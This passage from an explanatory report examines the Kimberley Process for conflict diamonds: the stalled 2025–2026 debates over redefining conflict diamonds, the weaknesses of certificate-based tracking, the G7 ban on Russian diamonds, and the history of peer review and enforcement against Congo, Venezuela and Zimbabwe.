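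The reference to Security Council sanctions would not have closed that gap for the most powerful states. Russia, like the other four permanent members of the Council, can veto any proposal to put its own forces or companies on a sanctions list. This veto power weakens the argument, which the coalition also rejected, that the KP should leave violence by states to the Security Council.

### Dubai, November 2025

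The plenary of 17–21 November included the first meeting of KP ministers since Interlaken in 2002. By the ADPA's count, Australia, Canada, the EU, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom refused the African wording. The chair, Ahmed bin Sulayem of the United Arab Emirates, counted only four refusals at the ministerial meeting and 30 participants in favour. In *Closing Remarks by KP Chair* (2025) he called the supporters an overwhelming majority. They were an overwhelming majority of the participants that took a side, but only half of the KP's 60 participants. About two dozen apparently backed neither side.

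The six objected that the new definition was still too narrow. According to EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025), the EU held that money from rough diamonds must never fund conflict of any kind, so the definition should also cover diamonds associated with armed conflict or with systematic or widespread violence by "State actors". The coalition took the same side. Its coordinator, Jaff Bamenjo, said that it did not want to be selective about whose violence was acceptable, and that a text that left out government abuses would lower standards.

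JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports a widespread belief in the KP that the EU had insisted on including state actors this time to target Russia. Hans Merket, a researcher at IPIS and member of the coalition, told the magazine that the EU would never accept a new definition in a scheme that certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free. He considered the attempt a lost cause from the beginning. The EU did not answer JCK's request for comment, but it complained in a statement that the KP had been prevented from discussing how Russian diamonds fund the war.

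African producers argued that including state forces in the definition could violate their sovereignty, went beyond the KP's purpose, and would politicise the scheme and divide its members. Falling demand for natural diamonds was already reducing their revenue, and Muchemwa said that the KP was important to consumer confidence. The ADPA also accused the EU of trying to bypass the KP with its own rules for the diamond trade. Bin Sulayem said that countries that had profited from the trade while Africans died in its wars were now denying Africa a reform.

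The WDC supported the African text. Its president, Feriel Zerouki, objected to the alternative on legal grounds, saying that treaties never use the term "state actors" and that the KP should adopt the UN's phrase "non-state armed groups". Although that phrase is familiar, it would settle the dispute in favour of one side, because it excludes armies and police by definition.

Both sides appealed to sovereignty. Ukraine asked how one KP country could use the proceeds of diamonds to attack another, and Bamenjo remarked that "in all cases, it's about sovereignty." African governments meant that outsiders should not judge how their forces behave at home, while Ukraine was objecting to an invasion. A narrower compromise might have covered wars between states but not police operations inside them, although Russia could have vetoed that too.

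The versions differ mainly in whether they reach beyond rebels, and whether they include the state:

| Version | Whose actions it covers | Conduct it covers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since 2003 | Rebel movements and their allies | Financing war against a legitimate government | Still in force |
| Joint proposal, 2018 | Not limited to rebels; includes public security forces | Systematic violence, forced labour, the worst child labour, violations of the laws of war, illicit financing of security forces | Plenary acknowledged it |
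| African producers' wording, 2025 | Armed groups outside the state, and anyone under Security Council sanctions | Financing armed conflict, or systematic or widespread violence | Six participants refused it |
| EU position, 2025 | All of these and state forces | Armed conflict, or systematic or widespread violence | African producers, Russia and Russia's allies opposed it |

Different participants blocked different reforms in Dubai. The WDC blamed a small number of participants, meaning the six, but Bamenjo said in his closing remarks that "vetoes came from all sides", and the table supports him. Still, the six rejected a text that would have improved on the existing one, at least on paper, and mining communities were left with a definition that covers neither soldiers nor private guards. The argument for refusing is that a partial reform might have made the certificates look more trustworthy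 while governments kept certifying diamonds obtained through their own abuses.

The plenary again ended without a communiqué, and the factions issued separate statements, most of which blamed the Western countries.

### New Delhi, December 2026

Zerouki had expected members to leave the definition alone until the next review cycle, which begins in 2028. But her successor at the WDC, Ronnie VanderLinden, told members at the opening of the New Delhi plenary on 30 November 2026 that they did not need "three more years of back and forth". He wanted a definition that governments could apply and traders could put into practice. He also asked for an agreed communiqué, a budget for the secretariat, and common terms for distinguishing natural diamonds from synthetic ones.

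Members adopted four decisions, all administrative. IANS lists them as how to fund the secretariat from 2027 to 2029, its budget for 2027, what to do when there is no vice-chair, and the choice of Armenia as the next vice-chair. On 4 December VanderLinden confirmed that both the definition and the terms for synthetic diamonds were still open. He did not say who had prevented agreement, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The WDC will ask Ghana to take up the definition when it becomes chair in 2027.

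The dispute over Russia had by then shifted from what the KP should do about Russian diamonds to whether members could discuss them. Ukraine tried to put the use of diamond revenue to finance armed conflicts on the agenda, but other participants blocked it. According to the Civil Society Coalition, members could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about Russia's diamonds. They issued no communiqué for the fourth year in a row, EUalive reports, so there is no agreed record of their disagreements.

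On 8 December, an EU spokesperson said it was "untenable" that the KP remained "paralysed by Russia and its allies", but did not name the allies. According to EUalive, at the 2022 and 2023 plenaries people most often named Belarus and China as joining Russia in blocking the subject. Ukraine referred more cautiously to Russia and "certain other participants".

Russia produced diamonds worth $2.72 billion in 2025, about 30 per cent of the world total by value, though EUalive describes the government's income from them as modest next to its income from oil and gas. A wider definition would do little by itself to stop the war, but it would make it very hard for the KP to keep certifying Russian diamonds as conflict-free. The EU and the G7 already reject that status and ban most Russian stones from their own markets. The diamond trade therefore has more money at stake than the Russian budget does,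 and Russia has a strong reason to use its veto.

### What a vote would have changed

Under Smillie's 75 per cent rule, the African wording would have passed in Dubai if only the participants that took a side were counted, since 30 were in favour and six against, or 83 per cent support. It would have failed if the rule required 75 per cent of the whole membership, which would have meant 45 votes. A voting rule therefore has to specify whether absent and silent members count, or it will lead to the same argument the KP has had over the meaning of consensus.

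The EU's version would have struggled under either count. If the ADPA's 15 member countries and Russia all voted against it, they would be just enough to reach the 16 participants needed to block a proposal in a full vote. If fewer participants voted, fewer would be needed to block it. So voting could have extended the definition to militias, mercenaries and private guards, but probably not to armies and police.

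The losing side would also have faced different consequences in the two cases. If the EU had lost the vote on the African wording, it could have applied that definition and kept stricter rules of its own. African governments that lost a vote on state forces would have had to let other countries judge their soldiers, or leave the scheme and lose the right to sell rough diamonds to its members. Some might have left, and their diamonds would again have reached the market through their neighbours.

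The KP cannot easily adopt Smillie's rule now. The consensus clause is part of the founding document, so replacing it requires consensus, and any government that wants to keep its veto can block the change. The governments at Interlaken could have included a voting rule for later amendments, before any of them had a veto to defend, although some might then have refused to join.

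## Tracking the goods and the ways around the certificate

Customs officers cannot recognise a conflict diamond by looking at it. They have to judge a parcel by its papers, so the KP depends on a chain of licences, seals, certificates and records that runs from the pit to the polishing factory. The rules are strictest at national borders, and most of the loopholes are within countries, before export or after import.

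### From the pit to the polishing factory

Suppose that a digger in West Africa finds some stones in river gravel, and that they end up in a polishing factory in Surat, in India. The founding document of the Kimberley Process lists undertakings that every participant should carry out, then adds an annex of recommendations to follow "where appropriate". Together they cover the whole journey:

| Step | What happens | Status |
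|---|---|---|
| Digging | The government licenses the digger and records who they are and where they may dig | Recommended |
| First sale | A licensed buyer makes any cash purchase through a bank, and keeps records of clients, amounts and values for five years | Recommended |
| Export office | An exporter takes a parcel, often the finds of many diggers, to the government's exporting authority | Each government must name an authority |
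| Declaration | The exporter declares that the parcel contains no conflict diamonds | Recommended |
| Certificate and container | The authority issues a KP certificate, and the parcel leaves in a tamper-resistant container | Required |
| Export notice | The authority e-mails the importing country the weight, value, origin or provenance, importer and certificate number | Recommended |
| Transit | Countries along the route make sure that the parcel leaves unopened | Required |
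| Arrival | The importing authority demands a valid certificate | Required |
| Inspection | It checks the seals, opens the container and compares the stones with the certificate | Recommended |
| Confirmation | It tells the exporting authority the certificate number, number of parcels, weight, importer and exporter | Required |
| Records | The original certificate stays available for three years, and both governments publish trade statistics | Required |

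The Kimberley Process document only recommends specific steps for controlling diamonds before they reach the export office, and it only recommends opening the container on arrival. Each participant must set up internal controls "designed to eliminate the presence of conflict diamonds" from its shipments, and penalties that are "dissuasive and proportional", but each government designs the controls and decides the size of the penalties through national law.

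The KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) interprets the duty strictly, as requiring controls that let officials trace rough diamonds at every step from mine to export, or from import to re-export. Yet it lists the licensing of miners among the measures that the KP only encourages, and officials can hardly trace a stone to an unlicensed digger. At a large mine, the company can weigh the stones as they come out of its own plant, but in a gravel field the first written record may be a trader's, and the trader can name any licensed digger as the source.

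Import offices also have many shipments to check. According to the Kimberley Process's *Annual Global Summary* (2026), participants issued 30,583 certificates in 2025 for 264 million carats of rough diamonds worth $25.3 billion. The average certificate covered about 8,600 carats worth $827,000. India received 19,091 certified shipments, or more than 70 every working day. An official who opens a container can weigh the stones and estimate their value, but has to trust the certificate for their origin.

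### Why a country cannot easily stay outside

Governments join mainly because participants may not trade rough diamonds with non-participants, and a few participants do most of the buying. A mining country outside the scheme cannot lawfully sell to India, the United Arab Emirates or the EU, which together took 85 per cent of recorded rough imports by value in 2025. A cutting country outside it cannot lawfully buy from Botswana, Russia or Angola, which together mined 70 per cent of that year's diamonds by value.

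The ban also had to accommodate Taiwan, a trading centre that could not join as a state because China objects to recognising it as one. KP statistics list it in a footnote as Chinese Taipei, a "rough diamond trading entity" that has met the minimum requirements, so its dealers can trade with participants.

The ban puts much more pressure on governments than on individuals, because a digger can carry a month's finds across a border in a pocket, while a government cannot move its mines. When a country is outside the scheme or suspended from it, its diamonds have no legal market at home but can still reach one through a neighbouring country. The ban therefore gives the government a reason to join, but it also gives miners a reason to smuggle until that happens.

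According to the coalition's guide, a certificate system also burdens honest traders, who need a certificate for every cross-border shipment. The system has to cover all the world's rough diamonds because it cannot distinguish rebels' diamonds from those of thieves or tax evaders.

### The traders' own paperwork

KP certificates accompany parcels only across borders. Inside a country, and after the stones are cut, the main continuous record is the industry's system of warranties. Each seller puts an assurance on the invoice, relying on the same assurance from the previous seller. Under the founding document, independent auditors were to verify individual companies and the industry was to set its own penalties, so that governments could trace transactions more easily.

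The guidelines now cover rough and polished stones and go beyond the KP's minimum requirements, according to the trade body Israeli Diamond Industry's *The Kimberley Process*. They also promote human rights and responsible business practices, which the KP's definition of conflict diamonds leaves out. On paper, the voluntary system therefore covers more than the official one. For example, a jeweller in New York can hold a warranty for a polished stone but not a KP certificate.

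Each statement relies on the one before it, so if a trader in a mining town lies about where a stone came from, ten later sellers can repeat the claim in good faith. An auditor who visits the jeweller can check that the invoice carries the right wording, but would have to trace the stone back through every sale to discover the lie. That is almost impossible once the stone has been mixed with others in several parcels.

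### Stones that cross a border before they get a certificate

Smugglers evaded the Angolan embargo by taking diamonds through a neighbouring country, and the same method works against the KP. A smuggler carries the stones across an unguarded border and sells them to a licensed buyer, who attributes them to a local digger. The export office then issues a genuine certificate that names the wrong country of origin.

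The Security Council embargoed diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire in 2005, and investigators suspected that the stones were leaving through neighbouring Ghana. According to the KP Civil Society Coalition, experts from the World Diamond Council helped the Ghanaian authorities identify stones that did not come from Ghana. Experts can sometimes tell that a parcel does not look like a country's usual output, so this check works best where a country's diamonds look distinctive.

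Statistics offer another check. A country cannot export diamonds that it has neither mined nor imported, so for any period:

stock at the end = stock at the start + production + imports − exports

If the result is negative, either the records are wrong or stones have come in from somewhere else. The KP expelled the Republic of Congo in 2004 after its exports far exceeded what it could have mined.

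Cameroon is a good recent test because its figures are small and run back to 2013. The Kimberley Process' *Cameroon* page shows that in 2024 the country exported 18,003 carats but mined only 11,220 and imported none. Exports exceeded that year's supply by 6,783 carats. The explanation could be old stock, which the earlier figures make it possible to estimate:

| | Carats | Declared value |
|---|---|---|
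| Production and imports, 2013–2023 | 25,972 | $4.62 million |
| Exports, 2013–2023 | 19,065 | $2.82 million |
| Unsold at the end of 2023 | 6,907 | $1.80 million |
| Production, 2024 | 11,220 | $0.33 million |
| Available for export in 2024 | 18,127 | $2.13 million |
| Exports, 2024 | 18,003 | $0.28 million |

By weight, Cameroon passes with 125 carats to spare, but only because it imported 151 carats in 2015 for which its own records show no KP certificate. Without those imports, it would fall 27 carats short. That shortfall is too small to mean much, since the country may have held some stock before 2013.

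The values are harder to explain. Cameroon exported nearly all its available diamonds in 2024, but officials had valued those stones at about $2.1 million when they were mined and at less than $0.3 million on export. Cameroon's valuers may have set the earlier figures too high, and diamond prices were falling. More worryingly, the better stones may have already left the country without papers and been replaced in the records by cheaper ones. The statistics are not enough to tell which of these happened.

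The figures count somewhat against the obvious suspicion that the extra stones came from the neighbouring Central African Republic. That country's official exports averaged $114 a carat in 2024, against $16 for Cameroon's. A smuggler could have picked out poor stones or declared a false price, but Cameroon's recorded production also changed at about the same time, from 3,306 carats at $82 a carat in 2023 to 15,382 carats at $16 in 2025. That looks more like a new source of low-grade stones.

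Errors in the data can be far larger than the volume any smuggling operation could plausibly move. The Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* for 2024 shows Lesotho exporting 1.24 million carats after mining 0.70 million and importing none. The production table in the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* for 2025 gives Lesotho the same output as the year before, 695,888.15 carats, probably because somebody entered the old figure again. The 2024 summary also puts Botswana's output at 28.2 million carats, whereas Rapaport's *Russia Largest Rough Producer by Value in 2025 for Third Year* puts it at 18.1 million, a difference larger than the annual output of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Kimberley Process seems to have revised the figure after publishing the summary.

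### Forged certificates and mixed parcels

Forging a certificate is risky if officials do their jobs. The importing authority has to report the certificate's number to the country that supposedly issued it, which can then see that it never issued the number or has already used it for another parcel. The recommended e-mail would expose a forgery even earlier, because an importing office that normally receives one for each parcel would notice that it was missing. But both safeguards fail if nobody compares the messages with the register.

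In principle, published statistics could reveal forgeries too, since a forged certificate adds a parcel to one country's imports but not to another's exports. Export offices counted 30,583 certificates in 2025 and import offices counted 30,469. The small difference is reassuring but proves little, because a parcel shipped around New Year can be counted as an export in one year and an import in the next, and a lost record in one place can cancel out a forgery in another. Some countries also keep poor counts, such as South Korea, which reported importing 41,979 carats in 2024 but no certificates.

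Smugglers don't need to forge a certificate if they can get a genuine one. During the Angolan war, rebel diamonds left the capital with authentic papers because traders had already mixed them with legal stones. Mixing can also happen after export, since the KP allows a dealer in a trading centre to combine stones from several countries and re-export them with a mixed-origin certificate.

Dealers mix stones from different origins for ordinary commercial reasons. A factory that cuts small white stones wants parcels of small white stones, wherever they come from. But mixing loses the information on the earlier certificates, and dealers have many opportunities to do it. Participants mined 98.8 million carats in 2025 and exported 264.1 million, so an average carat crossed a border between two and three times before cutting. The United Arab Emirates, the EU and India reported no diamond mining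 that year but issued three-quarters of all certificates. Under the founding document, governments are asked to break down their trade figures by origin only "wherever possible".

### Prices that rise in Dubai

A parcel of diamonds can have a legitimate origin, an accurate weight and a genuine certificate but a false price. Suppose an African exporter sells a parcel worth $1 million to a related company in Dubai for $750,000. If the export tax is 5 per cent, the African government loses $12,500. It also loses the chance to tax $250,000 of profit, which appears in Dubai when the related company resells the stones at their real value. Such underpricing need not finance a war, but a rebel group's trading partners could use it to hide part of their income.

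Comparing the average value per carat on arrival and departure gives a rough test. The figures below come from the import table in the Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* and the matching Kimberley Process' *Global Summary* of exports for 2025:

| Trading centre | Import value per carat | Export value per carat | Change | Carats exported as a share of carats imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | $78.49 | $103.56 | +32% | 98% |
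| European Union | $111.80 | $106.97 | −4% | 94% |
| China | $81.47 | $90.21 | +11% | 92% |
| Israel | $180.64 | $289.34 | +60% | 54% |

Israel has the largest rise, but it exported only about half as many carats as it imported. If its factories and dealers kept the cheaper stones, the average value per carat of its exports would rise even if no prices changed. In the extreme case where the stones they kept were worthless, the exports would have averaged $334 a carat, so selection alone could explain Israel's figure.

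The stones that stay in Dubai cannot explain why its exports are worth more per carat than its imports. Even if the 1.5 million carats that did not leave the Emirates had been worthless, the average export value would have been only $79.83 per carat. The Kimberley Process' *United Arab Emirates* page shows a rise in value per carat between import and export in every year from 2004 to 2025. The rise was 86 per cent in 2004 and has been between 24 and 32 per cent in each year since 2017. Over those 22 years the country imported just under 1.4 billion carats and exported almost exactly the same amount, so the pattern does not depend on which stones stay behind.

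In 2025 the Emirates' rough diamond exports were worth $2.1 billion more than their imports, for slightly fewer carats. Some of this increase is legitimate, because dealers sort mixed parcels into the sizes and qualities that factories want, hold auctions and take a profit. European dealers also sort and trade stones without a similar rise in value, but they may buy more stones that are already sorted. Officials would need independent valuations of the same parcels at both ends of the journey to distinguish legitimate added value from underpricing.

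The KP's normal cross-check does little to detect false prices. Its analysts compare one country's reported exports with its partner's reported imports, so if both governments record the false price, their figures match. The confirmation that importing authorities must send back does not have to state the value.

### Cut stones, which need no certificate

The scheme covers only rough diamonds, so its records end when a factory cuts the stone, which for most diamonds happens in India. India imported 106.1 million carats of rough in 2025 and re-exported 15.0 million. The other 91 million carats, equal to about 92 per cent of the year's world mine production, went mainly to India's polishing factories, though dealers may have kept some in stock.

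Once smuggled rough diamonds have been polished in a factory, they can be sold abroad without a KP certificate. The factory might have to invent a supplier for its accounts, but a foreign customs officer will see only a polished stone from, say, India. The system of warranties is supposed to cover the trade from there, but it relies on the same factory to be honest about where the diamonds came from.

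Russian diamonds are the clearest case. The United States banned diamonds of Russian origin in March 2022 but treated a stone cut in another country as a product of that country. Russian rough could therefore go to India with a KP certificate, be polished there and enter the United States legally. American buyers could avoid Russian stones only by asking their suppliers for more information than the law required.

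### The G7 ban on Russian diamonds

The United States, the EU and the other G7 members began trying to close this gap at the end of 2023. They could not rely on the KP, which certifies Russian diamonds as conflict-free and allows mixed parcels, which can hide where the diamonds came from. They needed to know a stone's country of origin even after it had been mixed with others and cut.

The G7 and the EU introduced the ban on Russian diamonds in stages. The EU stopped direct imports from Russia in January 2024. In March the G7 extended the ban to Russian stones of one carat or more that had passed through other countries, whether rough or polished, and in September it lowered the threshold to half a carat. The ban does not cover smaller stones or industrial diamonds.

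The EU requires importers of rough diamonds to bring parcels to an office in Antwerp with documents showing where the stones came from. It also planned a compulsory digital record that would follow each stone from that office through sorting and cutting to its sale. The American system relies more on importers, who declare that their diamonds are not Russian and must be able to support the claim.

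A KP certificate is one government's assurance about a whole parcel. The G7 system requires evidence about individual stones, which is reliable only if it begins at the mine. Large companies can produce this evidence fairly easily, but a parcel of alluvial diamonds may come from hundreds of diggers, some unlicensed, and its exporter may have only the KP certificate to show. African producers with no connection to Russia therefore bear part of the burden of excluding Russian stones, which helps explain their complaint that the EU was bypassing the KP.

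The EU first meant to introduce the compulsory record in September 2024, then postponed it to March 2025 and later to January 2026. The United States has also kept an exemption for Russian diamonds that were already outside Russia when the 2024 bans took effect. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that in August 2026 the US Treasury extended this exemption by a year, to September 2027. The importer has to show where the stone was on a particular day more than two years ago. A dealer who can fake this evidence can pass off a newly mined Russian diamond as one that left before the bans.

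Russia describes the whole effort as a failure. On 30 November 2026 its finance ministry said that the G7 had not managed to set up separate checks for Russian origin, according to *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026) from the Russian business news outlet РБК. The deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond, and predicted that diamonds would cost more in G7 countries than elsewhere. Коммерсантъ's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026) reports these remarks but gives no price data to support them. Because the ministry represents the country under sanctions, it has a strong interest in discouraging buyers from complying.

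Some of the evidence from the other side also suggests that enforcement is incomplete. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned the First Diamond Company, a Russian exporter. Former Alrosa employees founded it in May 2022, according to the EU document described in Вести.ru's *Первая алмазная компания и ряд золотодобытчиков РФ оказались под санкциями ЕС*. That was a month after the United States froze Alrosa's American assets and four years before the EU listed the new company. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) found that uneven enforcement lets importers choose the member states with the weakest controls. The audit covered trade sanctions in general, and sending rough diamonds through one office in Antwerp should reduce this risk for them, but polished stones can enter in many more places.

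KP statistics show little sign that the ban has reduced Russia's sales. Russia exported 30.4 million carats in 2024 and 29.8 million in 2025, a fall of 2 per cent, while world exports fell by 7 per cent. The average value per carat of its exports fell by 1 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the world. Two years is a short period, and most of the ban was already in force during 2024, so the figures cannot show what Russia would have earned without it. But they fit Moiseev's claim that the market has shifted towards the Gulf states, India and, to some extent, China. Even if the G7's document checks keep Russian diamonds out of its shops, Russia can still sell them elsewhere with a valid KP certificate.

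## Inspecting members and acting on violations

A KP certificate is only as reliable as the government office that issues it, and a customs officer in Antwerp cannot see how an office in Accra or Conakry works. Members therefore inspect each other by sending small teams. The teams have missed some large smuggling operations. In other cases the teams or outside investigators found serious violations, but the members could not agree on how to respond.

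### How members came to inspect each other

The founding document provided for inspections only where there were signs of "significant non-compliance", a term nobody ever defined, as Smillie (2010) notes in *Paddles for Kimberley*. Campaign groups had wanted regular independent monitoring but failed to win it, and Russia still treated its diamond production figures as a state secret. When members met at Sun City, South Africa, in October 2003, India, Australia, China and Zimbabwe were among those lobbying for annual written reports only, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. South Africa, the United States, the EU and Canada proposed peer review, in which members inspect one another.

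An inspection that June had helped their case. François Bozizé had seized power in the Central African Republic in March 2003, and the new authorities invited the KP to check whether they could still control their diamonds. Three government representatives, one person from industry and one from a campaign group spent a week there and reported that they were satisfied. According to IMPACT (2003), then called Partnership Africa Canada, even the inspected government was pleased and came to see the visit as a kind of training.

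Shortly before the Sun City plenary, campaign groups, the WDC and Israel suggested a compromise that would cover every member within three years but send teams only to countries that volunteered. The plenary adopted voluntary visits. In its report to the UN that December, the Kimberley Process (2003) said only that it was "desirable" for as many participants as possible to host one by 2006. JCK's *Kimberley Process Agrees to Peer Review* explains that supporters expected any country under suspicion to ask for a visit to clear its name. Venezuela later came under suspicion and did not ask for one.

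Members have revised the system twice, most recently in 2019. Benson, in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, describes the current rules for the WDC:

1. By 31 March, each participant reports on how it applied the scheme during the previous year. The monitoring group compares the report with the country's trade statistics.
2. At least once every five years, the participant hosts a review visit. The team usually has five members from governments, industry and civil society, and no participant or observer may send more than two of them.
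3. The visit usually fits into a working week. Early visits took about three days.
4. The team leader sends a draft to the KP chair and to the government under review, which can respond before the final version goes to the monitoring group.
5. Other members receive the final report, but the public does not.
6. The next team has to follow up on the recommendations of the last one.

The chair can send a review mission without waiting for the next routine visit, but the host government has to agree to this too, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition. A government with something to hide can refuse, and the other members then have to decide whether to punish it.

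Most governments did agree to visits. By November 2006, the Kimberley Process had sent teams to 34 of its 47 participants, 15 of them that year (Kimberley Process, 2006). Its report puts the number that had received or invited a visit at 43, but the attached communiqué puts it at 42. Partnership Africa Canada's *Killing Kimberley?* (2006) supports the lower figure. It counts 45 participants earlier that year and lists only Croatia, Indonesia and Venezuela as not having invited a visit. The other two participants without a visit or invitation were presumably the year's new members, New Zealand and Bangladesh.

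A few volunteers did most of the inspection work. The European Commission led the monitoring group and needed one full-time official to organise the visits. Partnership Africa Canada and Global Witness paid for the campaigners' place on almost every early visit. By 2010, some governments had still never joined a team.

### What the teams missed

Smillie, who had taken part in the KP for years, thought peer review was adequate when it worked well, but he gave three examples of it working very badly.

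In December 2005 a KP team visited Ghana, a month after Global Witness had reported that diamonds from rebel-held Côte d'Ivoire were leaving through neighbouring countries. The team therefore knew what to look for, but Smillie says it missed the Ivorian stones entirely. The following October, UN investigators reported that conflict diamonds worth up to $23 million a year were leaving Côte d'Ivoire, much of them through Ghana. The KP later told the UN that its team had also raised this possibility. Both accounts could be true, because the team's report was still a draft eight months after the visit and the team may have added the warning late.

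Guinea's recorded diamond production grew by about 600 per cent in three years, an increase that warranted close inspection. A team of nine went there in August 2008 but spent less than two hours outside the capital, although the diamonds come from far inland. The team took about a year to finish its report. By then the information was out of date, according to *Plenary 2009* (2009) in Other Facets, Partnership Africa Canada's newsletter.

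When a Kimberley Process team visited Venezuela in October 2008, the government arranged the whole programme, excluded civil society and kept the team away from the places where people mined and traded diamonds. The problem was large enough that the team still confirmed many of the findings Partnership Africa Canada had published two years earlier.

These are some of the worst cases, and Smillie chose them to argue for reform. But the KP's own 2006 review conceded much of his point, acknowledging that teams did not have time for the "penetrating research" needed to discover some kinds of non-compliance. A short visit shows inspectors how a control system is supposed to work. To find out how it actually works, they would have to talk to diggers and smugglers, as the UN investigators and campaign groups did, sometimes at personal risk. Other Facets adds that the governments with the weakest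 controls put things in order for the few days that a team was visiting.

Even good reports often had little effect. From 2004 onwards, review teams and others warned that Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sierra Leone could not say where up to half of their exported diamonds came from. *Other Facets* found little improvement by 2009. Richer countries ignored recommendations too. In June 2005 a team of six spent three days in New York and Washington reviewing the United States, according to JCK's *First U.S. Kimberley Process Review Visit Takes Place*. The team recommended better statistics and random spot checks, as two campaign groups had a year earlier. Partnership Africa Canada saw no sign of action until September 2006, when Congress's auditors made the same recommendations. Within days, the State Department and the American diamond industry said they were acting on all of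 them.

### Whether secrecy helps

Benson argues that the reports should be confidential because governments speak more openly in private and because the aim is to solve problems rather than to "name and shame". He says that many governments welcome the visits as free advice, and that most of the countries in difficulty have improved through programmes the teams recommended. Outsiders cannot check this because the reports are secret.

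Smillie and Other Facets reply that secrecy protects the wrong countries, because reports on Canada, Switzerland or Botswana contained nothing embarrassing, while governments with serious problems hid them from the inspectors anyway. Some reports also leaked. The interim report on Zimbabwe was on the internet within minutes of its completion in 2009, and the *Wall Street Journal* quoted the full draft before other KP members had received it.

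Brazil's experience suggests that publicity can achieve more than a confidential visit. In May 2005 Partnership Africa Canada published evidence of fraud in Brazil's certificate system. The government denied the allegations and attacked the group at that year's plenary. In February 2006 Brazil's federal police arrested several of the people named in the report, along with the man who had written the government's rebuttal. After a second report in April, Brazil stopped all diamond exports and found that 49 of the 147 certificates it had ever issued were fraudulent. It apologised to the group in June, the same month the KP's own team finally arrived.

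Brazil's police were willing to investigate, which must have helped. Venezuela and Zimbabwe also received a lot of bad publicity, but neither changed its behavior. Still, the KP had once kept its trade statistics secret too, for fear of commercial damage, and Smillie saw no ill effects after it published them.

### The Republic of Congo and the early removals

At first the KP was quick to remove members, and these decisions required little more than reading documents. In the summer of 2003 a committee examined every participant's laws and procedures, and the KP dropped nine countries from its list, including Brazil, Norway and Poland. It dropped Lebanon in April 2004 because the president had still not signed the necessary law, and readmitted it the following year, once the law was in force.

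The Republic of Congo was a harder case, because its government claimed to be complying. Early in 2004 members noticed that it was exporting far more diamonds than it seemed able to mine. Canada held the chair that year, and its representative flew to Brazzaville and persuaded President Denis Sassou-Nguesso to accept a review. In May the review team surveyed the mining areas from the air and concluded that neither local production nor official imports could explain the exports. On 9 July the KP announced that it had removed the country from its list.

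To return, Congo had to let independent experts survey its geology and establish how many diamonds it could produce. A French government institute did the survey, and the KP readmitted the country in November 2007 after another review. This is the KP's best example of enforcement because statistics raised the suspicion, inspectors confirmed it, and the KP punished Congo within two months and set a specific condition for its return. Smillie mentions no government that took Congo's side.

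### Côte d'Ivoire's diamonds in Ghana

Côte d'Ivoire's government had stopped all diamond exports before the KP began, because rebels held the mining areas. The KP could not punish the rebels, who were not members, and the government was the rebels' victim. The KP had leverage only over the neighbouring countries through which the diamonds were leaving, and some of those were not members either.

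Global Witness published its evidence in November 2005, while Russia was chair. Members passed a resolution calling for vigilance, and the Security Council imposed its embargo the next month. After that, little happened until the UN investigators reported in October 2006. Botswana, by then the chair, sent an envoy to Ghana within weeks and a minister to see its president. At the November plenary, members gave Ghana three months to tighten its controls or risk losing its KP status. Meanwhile, outside experts would inspect its exports, and a review mission would follow by the end of February 2007.

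Ghana cooperated and kept its membership. Partnership Africa Canada had feared that the KP was about to collapse, but after the plenary it revised its report to say much of its pessimism had been misplaced. The Ivorian mines stayed open, however, and by 2009 more people were digging there than before. Other Facets judged that the KP had had "zero impact" on the last country with officially recognised conflict diamonds. The Security Council lifted the embargo in April 2014, three years after the fighting ended.

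### Venezuela suspends itself

Venezuela stopped issuing certificates in 2005 and stopped communicating with the KP, but its miners kept digging, so all of its production was leaving illegally. Partnership Africa Canada reported in 2006 that Brazilian buyers were operating openly in the border town of Santa Elena. That November the plenary called for a review mission, but the team did not arrive until October 2008.

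Many people wanted the KP to expel Venezuela. After a bitter debate, members let it "self-suspend" in November 2008. Venezuela promised to halt all diamond mining and trade for at least two years while it reorganised the industry. Early in 2009 a Venezuelan state company renewed the mining leases of five cooperatives. In March the KP's chair, Namibia, praised the self-suspension as proof that the "KP family" stood together. Two months later, civil society investigators found that people were still mining diamonds and smuggling them abroad (Global Witness, 2009).

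The arrangement spared Venezuela the embarrassment of expulsion and the other members a vote, but it did not require Venezuela to pass any test. The Kimberley Process (2013) added one five years later by requiring a review mission before the country could take part fully again. It also told its chair to state clearly on its website that Venezuela could not trade in rough diamonds.

### The killings at Marange

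Thousands of people rushed to dig for diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, after a large find there in 2006. In 2008 the police and army drove them out. Davidson reports hundreds of casualties and quotes a digger who told Human Rights Watch that police had shot three people dead one night and ordered him and others to bury them. The digger said an officer told him to "consider them already buried" when he asked to dig out four colleagues trapped in a collapsed tunnel.

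Members could act without settling their dispute over whether these were conflict diamonds, because Zimbabwe was also failing to control its diamonds. A member that cannot stop smuggling breaks the KP's rules, regardless of who is committing the violence. Dealers had set up buying offices just across the border in Manica, Mozambique, and police in Dubai and India had seized smuggled Zimbabwean stones.

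The Kimberley Process (KP) took months to arrange a review mission, which visited Zimbabwe from 30 June to 4 July 2009. Smillie writes that the mission's findings were clear but its recommendations were vague. At the plenary in Namibia that November, members decided not to suspend Zimbabwe. They agreed on a work plan with it and appointed a monitor, Abbey Chikane of South Africa, whose instructions left out almost everything in dispute. Smillie attributes this mainly to the support Zimbabwe received from South Africa and other neighbours. When the UN General Assembly prepared its yearly resolution on the KP, Zimbabwe and Venezuela succeeded in keeping their own names out of it, and China succeeded in keeping out any mention of human rights.

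Members then argued over when Zimbabwe could export diamonds from Marange again. In June 2010 negotiators in Tel Aviv worked through several nights without reaching agreement, Other Facets reports. Zimbabwe used the consensus rule to block action against itself, according to a summary published with an article by the humanitarian news agency IRIN (2010). Also in June, Global Witness' *Return of the blood diamond* (2010) accused the country's ruling politicians and generals of trying to take over the diamond wealth through violence and secretive joint ventures. In July members allowed two supervised exports.

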